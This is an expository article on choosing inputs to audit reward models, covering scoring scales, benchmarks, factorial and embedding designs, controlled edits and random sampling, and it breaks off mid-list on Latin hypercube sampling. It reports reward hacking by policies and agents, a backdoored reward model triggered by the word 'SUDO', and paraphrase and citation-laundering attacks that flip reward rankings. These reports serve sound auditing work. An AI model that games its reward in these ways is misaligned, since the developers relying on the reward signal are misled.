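# Space-Filling and Adaptive Experimental Design for Auditing Reward Models

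## What a reward-model audit measures and what it costs

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good a human judge would find the response. Developers of language models use this number in place of human judgments because training requires far more judgments than people can supply. People have compared the number with human judgment only on the examples used to train and test the model, so it may be wrong on other examples without anyone having noticed.

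To find where a reward model's scores are wrong, an auditor picks some inputs, obtains a trusted judgment on each, and compares it with the model's score. Trusted judgments are expensive, so the auditor can afford only a limited number, and what the audit can find depends mostly on which inputs the auditor picks. Statisticians developed methods for a similar choice decades ago, when they had to pick inputs for computationally demanding simulations. No published study seems to have compared the main families of these methods on a reward model, so much of the evidence about them comes from other systems.

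### How a reward model learns, and what developers do with it

Reward-model training starts from comparisons in which an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer.

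Write p for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the responses, and r(p, y) for the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂ given p) = σ(r(p, y₁) − r(p, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all the pairs. The function r is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

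The finished reward model has two main uses, reinforcement learning and selection. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a second language model, the policy, so that its responses score highly on average. They subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift into exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In selection, developers use the scores without changing the policy. They either generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n), or score a large dataset and keep the top share. Both uses search for high scores, so they find responses that score highly by mistake more often than ordinary sampling would.

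The running example is an invented company that offers an assistant for questions about medicines. The annotators whose judgments trained its reward model worked quickly and liked thorough, confident answers. On most questions the model's scores agree with what a pharmacist would say, but an answer that is long, confident and gives the wrong dose scores very well. The fault appears only when all three features are present, so short wrong answers and long hesitant ones score about as they should. The elements of this example are realistic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports preference models whose treatment of length, jargon and vagueness departed from human preferences.

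### The audit error

The reference label for an input x is the trusted judgment on x, which might come from an expert, a strong test suite or a careful panel. The audit error g(x) is the measured disagreement between the reward model and the reference label at x. The auditor sets a threshold t, and the misspecified region is the set of inputs where g(x) > t.

Suppose the pharmacists and the reward model both mark answers from 0 to 10, and the threshold t is 3. An answer that the pharmacists mark 2 and the reward model marks 8 has an error of 6, so it lies inside the region. An answer they mark 6 and 7 has an error of 1 and lies outside. If t is low, the region includes many differences of taste, while a high t limits it to the largest errors. There is no mathematical rule for choosing the right value.

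The supposition of a common scale is false for most reward models. Take any function c(p) of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that r′(p, y) = r(p, y) + c(p). Then

r′(p, y₁) − r′(p, y₂) = r(p, y₁) + c(p) − r(p, y₂) − c(p) = r(p, y₁) − r(p, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on this difference, so r and r′ predict the same choices, rank the responses to each prompt in the same order and give the same best-of-n picks. They therefore cannot be distinguished with any amount of preference data. A score of 8 on one prompt may mean the same as a score of 2 on another.

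This freedom matters in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts, as opposed to between responses to the same prompt. For six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, the share ran from 0.34 to 0.64. For the human ratings on the same prompts it was −0.01, which is to say none. An auditor who subtracted ratings from raw scores there would mostly be measuring offsets. (Regression on ratings, the other common way to train a reward model, does penalize a wrong level, though three of the six models had learned that way and they showed large shares too.)

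Differences between reward scores are no safer to interpret than the scores themselves. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a bias measure of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another. The contrast mainly reflects the models' different scoring units. The training data also don't record how strongly people preferred one response to another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, so the model has to infer its strength by generalizing across comparisons.

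One remedy is to audit pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reference label becomes q, the share of experts who prefer the first response. A natural audit error is |σ(r(p, y₁) − r(p, y₂)) − q|. The offset cancels in the subtraction, and if the experts are unanimous, the error exceeds 0.5 exactly when the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order. However, the error is measured for the pair as a whole, so the auditor still has to work out which response caused it.

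The other remedy is to standardize. The auditor scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, then does the same to the human ratings. Scoring the extra responses takes little compute, but getting several expert ratings for every prompt uses up the budget quickly.

Standardizing scores can also remove real differences in answer quality between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. The subtraction left rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In that pool, drawn from the older HelpSteer dataset, some prompts had better answers than others, and the raw offsets partly reflected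 those differences. Standardized scores therefore suit an audit of a reward model that chooses among answers to one prompt. If developers use the model to filter data across prompts, its offsets are part of the behaviour under audit, and removing them hides errors.

### Comparing two reward functions

Researchers in robotics and games faced a similar problem earlier, with reward functions learned from demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterize how many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour. If several functions describe one objective equally well, an auditor needs a distance that treats them as equal.

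Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, supplied one, the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Here a reward function R(s, a, s′) pays an agent for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. Two functions count as equivalent if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a "shaping" term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount on future reward. Shaping terms never change which policy is best. The calculation first removes them by replacing R with

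C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two cancel, and the other terms cancel the rest. Subtracting a prompt's mean score is a simpler version of the same move. The second step draws many transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution", computes the correlation ρ between the two converted functions over those transitions, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites. When the reward depends only on reaching a goal state, the conversion changes nothing that a correlation can register, and *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly correlates the raw rewards.

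A later framework, *STARC* (2023), restates EPIC as half a weighted root-mean-square difference between the two functions after rescaling. This form shows that EPIC is an average over the coverage distribution, so a fault in a region that the distribution rarely samples has little effect on the result.

To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called "Mirage" that matched the true reward everywhere except near a decoy spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 over a randomly acting agent's movements, 0.00005 over an expert's, and 0.397 over a mixture of the two, which strayed near the decoy more often. Over the random agent's movements, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than a reward learned from preference comparisons, whose distance was 0.069. But agents trained on the preference-based reward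 achieved a true return of −5.57, nearly as good as the −5.19 from training on the true reward, while agents trained on Mirage achieved −30.4.

Their theorem has the same dependence. It bounds the loss from optimizing the wrong reward by the EPIC distance times several constants. One of these, K, must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its probability under the coverage distribution is at least the frequency with which the optimized policies make it. If the policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes, K becomes huge and the bound is almost uninformative. For the medicines assistant, the equivalent decoy is a long, confident, wrong answer. If the current assistant seldom gives such answers to customers' questions, a correlation over ordinary traffic will look excellent until training starts to produce them.

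### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

An older study gives names to the ways in which a reward departs from what its designers want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty reward functions by hand for small simulated tasks, among them traffic control and a pandemic response. These were neither learned functions nor language models, so the work is useful now mainly for its vocabulary. Their illustrations come from traffic:

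- Misweighting: the reward has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. A planner wants short commutes and little acceleration, since acceleration costs fuel, but the reward gives acceleration too small a penalty.
- Wrong ontology: the reward uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- Wrong scope: the reward measures the right thing in too small an area. A city monitors speed only on highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

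Five of the nine faulty reward functions led agents to behaviour with a low true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. With average speed as the reward, small policies learned to merge onto the highway politely. Larger policies parked the car on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Such failures occurred even though the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the tasks.

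The medicines example is mostly an ontological error, in which length and a confident tone serve as proxies for correctness. The distinction is somewhat useful to an auditor because the kinds of error are probably distributed differently. Wrong proportions would tend to cause mild errors over a wide area. A scope error lies, by definition, outside the area anyone has been measuring, so repeating the old checks will not find it.

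### Two costs and three goals

Each value of g(x) requires a score, which takes one run of the reward model, and a reference label, which usually takes much longer to obtain. If a pharmacist needs fifteen minutes to check an answer, 200 labels take fifty working hours. In that time, the reward model could score the company's whole log of past answers. The auditor can therefore know the score part of g(x) almost everywhere before collecting any labels.

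Labels also keep some of their value when developers retrain the reward model. A pharmacist's verdict on an answer still holds, and only the model's scores need to be recomputed. Gleave and colleagues propose a formal version of this reuse, in which an auditor queries the expensive true reward a limited number of times, fits a stand-in that lies within a distance ε of it, and compares all later reward models with the stand-in. The triangle inequality then guarantees that each model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

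How to allocate the labels depends on which of three things the auditor wants to know. The first is the average error over some population of inputs, such as last month's questions. The second is the value of g(x) across the whole input space, or at least where the misspecified region begins and ends. The third is which inputs have the worst errors, meaning the largest g(x).

Suppose long, confident, wrong answers make up 1% of the company's traffic, with an error of 6, and that the error is 0.5 everywhere else. The average error is then 0.555, close to the 0.5 it would be without the fault. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about two of the bad ones, which is enough for estimating the average but too few to establish that the large errors require both length and confidence. An auditor looking for the worst errors would do better to use the remaining labels on answers similar to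 the first bad one found. But the average error in that sample would be far too high, and the auditor would learn little about the other 99% of traffic.

The right design, meaning the rule or list that fixes which inputs the auditor checks, depends on the goal. Random draws from real traffic work well for estimating the average error. Mapping the errors requires inputs that are rare in traffic, and finding the worst errors requires a search that uses earlier results to choose what to check next. The average is the easiest of the three to obtain, but it is probably the least informative for a reward model that is about to guide training, since optimization moves away from the inputs used to compute it.

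### Fixed benchmarks

Most developers run their reward model on a public benchmark instead of designing an audit. The benchmark is itself a design, but someone else fixed it in advance, and it is the same for every reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three others, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The best model in the paper's table scored 84.1% overall and 66.3% on following precise instructions.

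The benchmark is still in regular use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) evaluates a new reward model on it, alongside RM-Bench, RMB and JudgeBench. Top scores on some of these tests are close to the maximum. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a best average of 96.0 on RM-Bench and 93.5 on its hard part, where a well-known earlier model scored 49.3. Newer domains leave more room for improvement. *OSReward* (2026), which covers judges of agents that operate computers, gives about 90% accuracy as a common working threshold for a training reward, and the best judge it tested scored 89.7%.

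A benchmark score predicts how well a reward model selects responses more reliably than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of responses picked by best-of-16. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some high scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training.

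For an auditor, the greater weakness is that a benchmark score is an average over a list that nobody designed for this reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides an indirect test. Further training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' miscalibration on all three, with a 17.9% reduction for vagueness, while average RewardBench scores changed by about 0.9%. If fixing such faults barely changes the score, a model that has them can presumably still score well. The medicines company could therefore choose a top-ranked reward model without learning anything about how it handles wrong doses.

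### What computer experiments offer

The alternative comes from a branch of statistics developed for computer simulations. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, list engineering uses of simulation including airflow over a wing, combustion in a flame and nuclear reactor safety. A single run can take a great deal of computation. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, define a computer experiment as a set of runs of such a program with various inputs, commonly done to fit a predictor of its output that takes less computation. Their approach treats the unknown output as a random function, which yields a prediction at every untried input and an estimate of that prediction's uncertainty.

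Choosing which inputs to run is then a design problem. Nobody knows the shape of the output before the first run, and *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) gives this as the reason to spread the runs over the whole input space, using Latin hypercubes and similar layouts. In a reward-model audit, the audit error g(x) replaces the program's output, and buying a reference label replaces an expensive run.

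The translation fails in two respects. Most of these programs are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, conclude that replication (measuring the same point again), randomization and blocking are irrelevant in such experiments. Human labels, however, are noisy. For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list reliabilities of 0.71 to 0.76 for the mean of three raters, so roughly a quarter of the variation in those means is rater noise. A single surprising g(x) may therefore come from a pharmacist's mistake, and the company has to decide whether to use its 200 labels to rate 200 answers once or 100 answers twice.

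The other failure concerns the inputs. A simulation has a modest number of numerical settings, each with a lowest and a highest value, so its input space is a box and "spread evenly" has an obvious meaning. A prompt with its response is a string of words of no fixed length. Language models convert text into numbers, but even in a model as small as LLaMA 7B the internal representation has 4,096 dimensions, according to Liu and colleagues. Lin and Tang call covering a high-dimensional space with a limited number of points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking", and they have ordinary simulations in mind, where every point in the box is a valid input. Text is harder to cover because most points in a 4,096-dimensional box don't correspond to anything a person would write.

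## Turning prompts and responses into a space that can be sampled

The auditor has to define which inputs are allowed and how to measure the distance between two of them, because text doesn't come as numerical settings with fixed ranges. These choices limit which faults any design can find. Auditors can describe texts by named factors, convert them into vectors, make controlled edits to existing texts or, when the answers are very short, test every possible answer.

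### Named factors

An auditor who uses factors writes down properties of the prompt and response that might matter, and gives each property a few levels. The medicines company might choose six factors with three levels each:

- length: short, medium, long
- tone: hesitant, neutral, confident
- correctness: right dose, no dose, wrong dose
- medicine: painkiller, antibiotic, heart medicine
- language: English, Spanish, Polish
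- formatting: plain paragraphs, one short list, headings and lists

An input is then a combination such as "long, confident, wrong dose, painkiller, English, plain paragraphs", and a person or a language model writes an answer that fits it. The distance between two combinations is the number of factors on which they differ. A full factorial experiment would test all 3⁶ = 729 combinations. At fifteen minutes per label, that would take 182 hours of pharmacists' time, and the company has 50 hours.

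Research on reward-model bias offers many candidate factors. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark with separate subsets for length, appeals to authority, assertiveness, sycophancy and concreteness, among others, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds answer position and redundant whitespace. Some factors are easy to measure in existing text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts line breaks to estimate the number of paragraphs. An auditor can also search existing data for a particular combination of factors instead of writing new text. *BiasReducer* searched real conversations for pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times longer and no less heavily formatted, then kept those where people preferred the shorter response.

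To save labels, a fractional factorial design tries only some of the combinations. Statisticians usually take them from an orthogonal array, a table in which every combination of levels of any two columns (or three, in stronger arrays) appears equally often. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review, calls this the arrays' most important use in statistics. For the medicines company, number the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2 in the order listed. The company tries all 81 combinations of length, tone, correctness and medicine, and calculates the other two levels:

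language = length + tone + correctness (mod 3)

formatting = length + 2 × tone + medicine (mod 3)

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. The 81 labels take about 20 hours. Any three factors still show all 27 of their combinations, three times each, so three of the answers are long, confident and wrong.

For those three answers, however, the first formula gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 0, so all three are in English. The company would find the fault but couldn't tell whether it also occurs in Spanish and Polish. Statisticians call it aliasing when two explanations predict the same results at every point in the design. A few extra labels would settle the question here, if the company noticed the problem.

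Smaller fractions can mislead more seriously. Suppose the company keeps only length, tone and correctness, with two levels each, and tries half of the eight combinations: long-confident-wrong, long-hesitant-right, short-confident-right and short-hesitant-wrong. The audit error is 6 for the first and 0.5 for the others. Long answers then have an average error of 3.25 and short ones 0.5, and the same gap of 2.75 appears for tone and for correctness. A model that adds a separate effect for each factor fits all four results perfectly. But it predicts an error of 3.25 for a long, confident and right answer, which is above the threshold of 3, when the true error is 0.5. If the company had tried the other four combinations instead, it would have missed the fault completely, because they all have an error of 0.5.

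Fractional designs rely on the assumption that effects requiring three or more factors at once are usually negligible. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) shows why this assumption matters even in a fairly large fraction. The study trained small language models with five design features switched on or off, using 16 of the 32 combinations and training each twice. This separates all the single and pairwise effects from each other, but each pairwise effect remains mixed with the joint effect of the other three features. According to the study, a small measured effect could therefore hide two large ones with opposite signs. In a reward-model audit with the same layout, a fault that depends on length, tone and correctness together could look like a joint effect of language and formatting.

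The assumption is probably riskier for reward models than for most industrial processes, because developers have likely already noticed any large fault that depends on length alone. A property that nobody thinks of also has no column in the table, so the design varies it only by accident, and more labels cannot fix this.

### Embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector without requiring a list of factors, and its training places texts with similar meanings near each other. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The company can embed its whole log of past answers without anyone reading them, then use any design that requires only distances.

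Two texts can be close in topic and wording even when one is right and the other wrong. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grants, one stating that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this kind of result to the fact that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them. A statement and its denial tend to have similar surroundings.

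*Focus On Facts* (2026) measured the problem with sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the wording, and a near-copy that changed a fact. A general-purpose embedding model placed the rewrite closer to the original than the near-copy in only 0.42% of cases. Further training for this purpose raised the figure to only 29.37%. For the medicines company, "take 500 mg" and "take 5,000 mg" are likely to be close neighbours, so a design that spreads its points evenly would tend to include only one of them.

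Using the reward model's internal vectors instead doesn't solve this, but together with labels they show where some errors must be. Suppose two answers to a question have almost the same vector just before the output layer, so both receive a score of about s. If the pharmacists mark them 9 and 2, the errors |s − 9| and |s − 2| add up to at least 7, so the larger is at least 3.5 whatever s is. Close pairs with different labels are therefore good places to look for errors, though the vectors alone can't identify which pairs those are.

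The other difficulty is that much of the vector space contains no real text. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) decoded random vectors using a network trained to turn sentences from restaurant reviews into vectors and back, and got strings such as "told 18th maintenance crappy awsome devoured confit". Ordinary embedding models have no decoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) recovers text from a vector by searching for text whose embedding is as similar as possible to the target. An auditor who placed points evenly in the vector space would have to run such a search for each point, and the embedding of the text it found would usually not be at that point.

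Designs based on embeddings are therefore chosen from a finite pool of real texts, for instance by repeatedly taking the candidate farthest from those already chosen. The pool limits what the audit can find. Long, confident, wrong answers are rare in the company's log, so the company could enlarge the pool with answers generated from factor combinations or by a policy that has already had some training against the reward model.

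### Controlled edits

A controlled edit changes one property of an existing prompt and response and holds the rest fixed. Its main advantage is that the auditor often knows in advance how the reference labels should compare. For example, a pharmacist's mark should stay about the same if a paraphrase preserves an answer's meaning, but fall if an edit changes 500 mg to 5,000 mg. The auditor can therefore test many edits with few or no new labels.

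Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of edit to the examples in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. Ordinary paraphrasing by a language model lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the category of prompt. It is hard to make an edited response exactly equivalent to the original. Adding quotation marks around an answer, for example, preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly measured whether the reward model still ranked the two responses correctly, because a change of style that affects both should not change their order.

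*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started from pairs of responses that a reward model ranked correctly and searched for paraphrases that would reverse the ranking. The search used gradients to find the five tokens (words or pieces of words) in each response that most influenced the gap between the scores. GPT-4o, instructed to preserve the meaning, then rewrote the text at those positions. The search repeated these steps up to 15 times and stopped as soon as the worse response scored at least as high as the better one. A separate test appended a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. It tried five such pairs of phrases and counted a success if any pair reversed the ranking.

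The test pairs came from Anthropic HH, a dataset about harmlessness, and TruthfulQA, which contrasts truthful and false answers. The percentages of reversed rankings include only pairs that the model initially ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Dataset | Correct at start | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Anthropic HH | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
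| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | Anthropic HH | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | Anthropic HH | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Beaver-7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Anthropic HH | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | TruthfulQA | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

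These rates are much higher than the losses in reWordBench, but the two are not comparable. A drop in accuracy is a net figure, in which pairs that become correct offset pairs that become wrong, while the table counts only pairs that become wrong. The table also gives the success rate of a search with up to 15 attempts, which indicates how often the search can find a damaging paraphrase but is little evidence of how often a random one does damage. The paraphrase results depend on GPT-4o having kept the meaning, as instructed. The results for added phrases are harder to interpret, since an answer that warns readers against itself is arguably a worse answer. For three of the models, the TruthfulQA rates cover only a minority of pairs, because those models ranked most pairs wrongly before any edits.

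Researchers deliberately corrupted 10% of Poisoned-Reward-7B's training data. Inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt then reversed 92.5% of the model's correct rankings on Anthropic HH and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. This fault is close to the worst case for the other input spaces, because it depends on a meaningless word that nobody would list as a factor and that a pool of ordinary prompts would almost never contain.

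Language models also tend to change more than the auditor asked for when they edit text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then telling GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized initial vowels. *RATE* therefore rewrites the text a second time, back to the original property, and compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typing errors and also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

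For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found a much larger effect of length when they compared long responses with short ones in a dataset than when they compared the rewrites. But their proof that the side effects cancel assumes that the rewriter makes the same sorts of side change in both directions, and that those changes add the same amount to the score whatever the level of the property under test. The medicines fault could break the second assumption, because if lengthening a wrong answer also makes it sound more confident, the two changes together raise its score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The method also measures only how sensitive the score is to a property, so it can't show whether a reward model is wrong to favour long answers, which depends on whether the experts favour them too.

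Side effects are easier to avoid when the input is a structured record. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui et al., 2026) audited a reward for AI agents that search a collection of documents and answer with citations. The reward was a hand-written formula with fixed weights for answer quality, supporting evidence, search cost and various violations, so the results show how well the audit method works but aren't evidence about learned reward models. One edit deleted all the agent's searches. Another replaced a citation with a document number that doesn't exist. A third, "citation laundering", replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. All three left the question and the answer unchanged. Each edit breaks a rule by construction, so the edited version should score lower, and *HERALD* counted a failure whenever it scored the same as the original or higher.

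On 593 questions, the first two edits never succeeded. Citation laundering succeeded in 4.30% of cases when the auditors used the replacement passage that best matched the wording of the question and answer, and in 6.66% when they used the highest-scoring of up to eight replacements. With a different method of ranking passages, the rate rose from 4.38% with one candidate to 13.74% with sixteen. The best of the eight replacements lowered the reward by 0.489 on average, so an audit that checked only averages would have passed this formula. An extra penalty of 1.2 for citing unretrieved passages reduced the successes to zero. A larger set of penalties left a failure rate of 3.37%, because swapping the citation sometimes removed another penalty on the original answer.

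The two edits that never succeeded could still succeed occasionally on other questions. If an edit succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 593 independent questions is (1 − p)⁵⁹³. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.50%, so Liu and colleagues report 0.50% as the upper bound. The bound applies only to those edits on similar questions, and a different edit could succeed far more often.

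### Complete enumeration

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, an auditor can score every one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The six models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens each and the four built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000, so this one prompt produced roughly 1.8 million scores. The tokens include words in many languages, word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

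The models disagreed considerably, including two from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and also ranked "sonder" very high, a word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse".

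To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. They had each model score more than 7,000 of these items as answers to a similar prompt. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. If there are no ties, these figures mean that two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the users agree on about 65%. The users ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The comparison is rough, because the users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and the site asked them only "Which do you rank higher?"

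Part of the disagreement comes from the language models that reward models are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested the same ten models with 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists had classified. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was already present in the language models before reward training.

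Some answers, including "depends" and, again, "sonder", scored well whether the prompt asked for the "best thing ever" or the "worst thing ever", and many scored badly on both. With "best" in the prompt, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, while with "worst", five showed the opposite pattern. Testing a reward model on one wording of a question therefore reveals less than it might seem to about its behaviour on the opposite wording.

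Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the evidence for it is weak on "best" and fairly strong on "worst".

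The most worrying results concern identity groups. One model ranked "homosexuals" next to last among all its tokens as an answer to the "greatest thing" prompt. "Black people" ranked around 203rd in EloEverything but averaged 6,591st across the models. Christian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that words for minorities are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected examples of the training data, so reward models learn to give the words themselves lower scores. Scoring every token revealed the problem without anyone having to suspect it beforehand, whereas an auditor working from a list of style factors would have missed it.

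Enumeration quickly becomes impractical for answers longer than one token. At 10,000 answers per second, scoring every one-token answer from a vocabulary of 128,000 would take 13 seconds. Scoring every two-token answer (128,000² ≈ 16 billion) would take 19 days, and scoring every three-token answer would take about 6,600 years. For longer answers, the researchers switched to a guided search, which examines only a tiny part of the space. One-word answers are also unlike most of what a reward model scores in use, and the researchers are unsure how far the findings carry over to training.

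Even where every response can be enumerated and scored, the scores alone reveal hardly any errors. Finding errors also requires knowing how good each answer is, which nobody has established for answers like "sonder". Having a person spend ten seconds on each of 256,000 tokens would take 711 hours. The errors are also not necessarily among the highest and lowest scores, where researchers naturally look. "LOVE" may well deserve its high score, while an answer in the middle could belong at the bottom.

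## Random and space-filling designs

The simplest way to choose inputs is to fix the whole list before labeling starts. The medicines company could send its pharmacists all 200 answers at once, and they could work through them in any order. But a bad answer found on the first day would not affect which answers they check on the second.

Most of these one-shot designs assume numerical factors, such as length or a confidence rating. The auditor rescales each factor to run from 0 to 1, so an input with d factors becomes a point in a d-dimensional cube.

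### Independent random sampling

A random design draws every factor of every point independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the texts already exist in a pool, the auditor numbers them and draws n numbers at random. If a failure region holds a share v of the probability, one draw misses it with probability 1 − v, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ.

The probability that 200 random answers all miss the fault that makes up 1% of the company's traffic is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Reducing this below 5% would take 299 answers. For a fault in 0.1% of traffic, 200 random answers would all miss 82% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the number of dimensions, d, so a region with 1% of the probability is equally hard to hit whether the inputs have two dimensions or 4,096.

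Random points also clump. The textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* points out that a random design of any reasonable size almost certainly has some points right next to each other, which leaves gaps elsewhere. If neighbouring inputs have similar errors, the second label in a clump is mostly wasted.

### Grids and the fill distance

The fill distance measures the gaps. For design points x₁, …, xₙ it is

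h = max over x of (min over i of ‖x − xᵢ‖),

the distance from the worst-covered input to its nearest design point. Any ball whose radius exceeds h must contain a design point, because the ball's centre is itself within h of one.

Suppose two factors matter and the failures form a disc of radius 0.1 somewhere inside the unit square. The disc's area is 0.0314, so 64 random points all miss it with probability (1 − 0.0314)⁶⁴, about 13%. A grid of 64 points, one at the centre of each cell when the square is divided into 8 × 8 equal cells, always hits the disc. The inputs farthest from any grid point are the cell corners, at a distance of half a cell's diagonal, 0.125 × √2 / 2 = 0.088, which is less than the disc's radius.

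The same grid does badly if only one factor matters. Its 64 points have just eight different values of each factor, 0.125 apart, and each value is repeated eight times. A fault that occurs when length lies in a band covering 10% of its range can fit between two of those values. If the band is equally likely to lie anywhere, the grid misses it 19% of the time, while 64 random points miss it 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴).

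### Latin hypercube sampling

McKay, Beckman and Conover, in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, introduced Latin hypercube sampling in 1979. It prevents this repetition by giving every point its own slice of every factor. The algorithm for n points has three steps:

1. Cut the range of each factor into n equal slices, numbered 1 to n.
2. For each factor separately, shuffle the numbers 1 to n and deal them out to the points.
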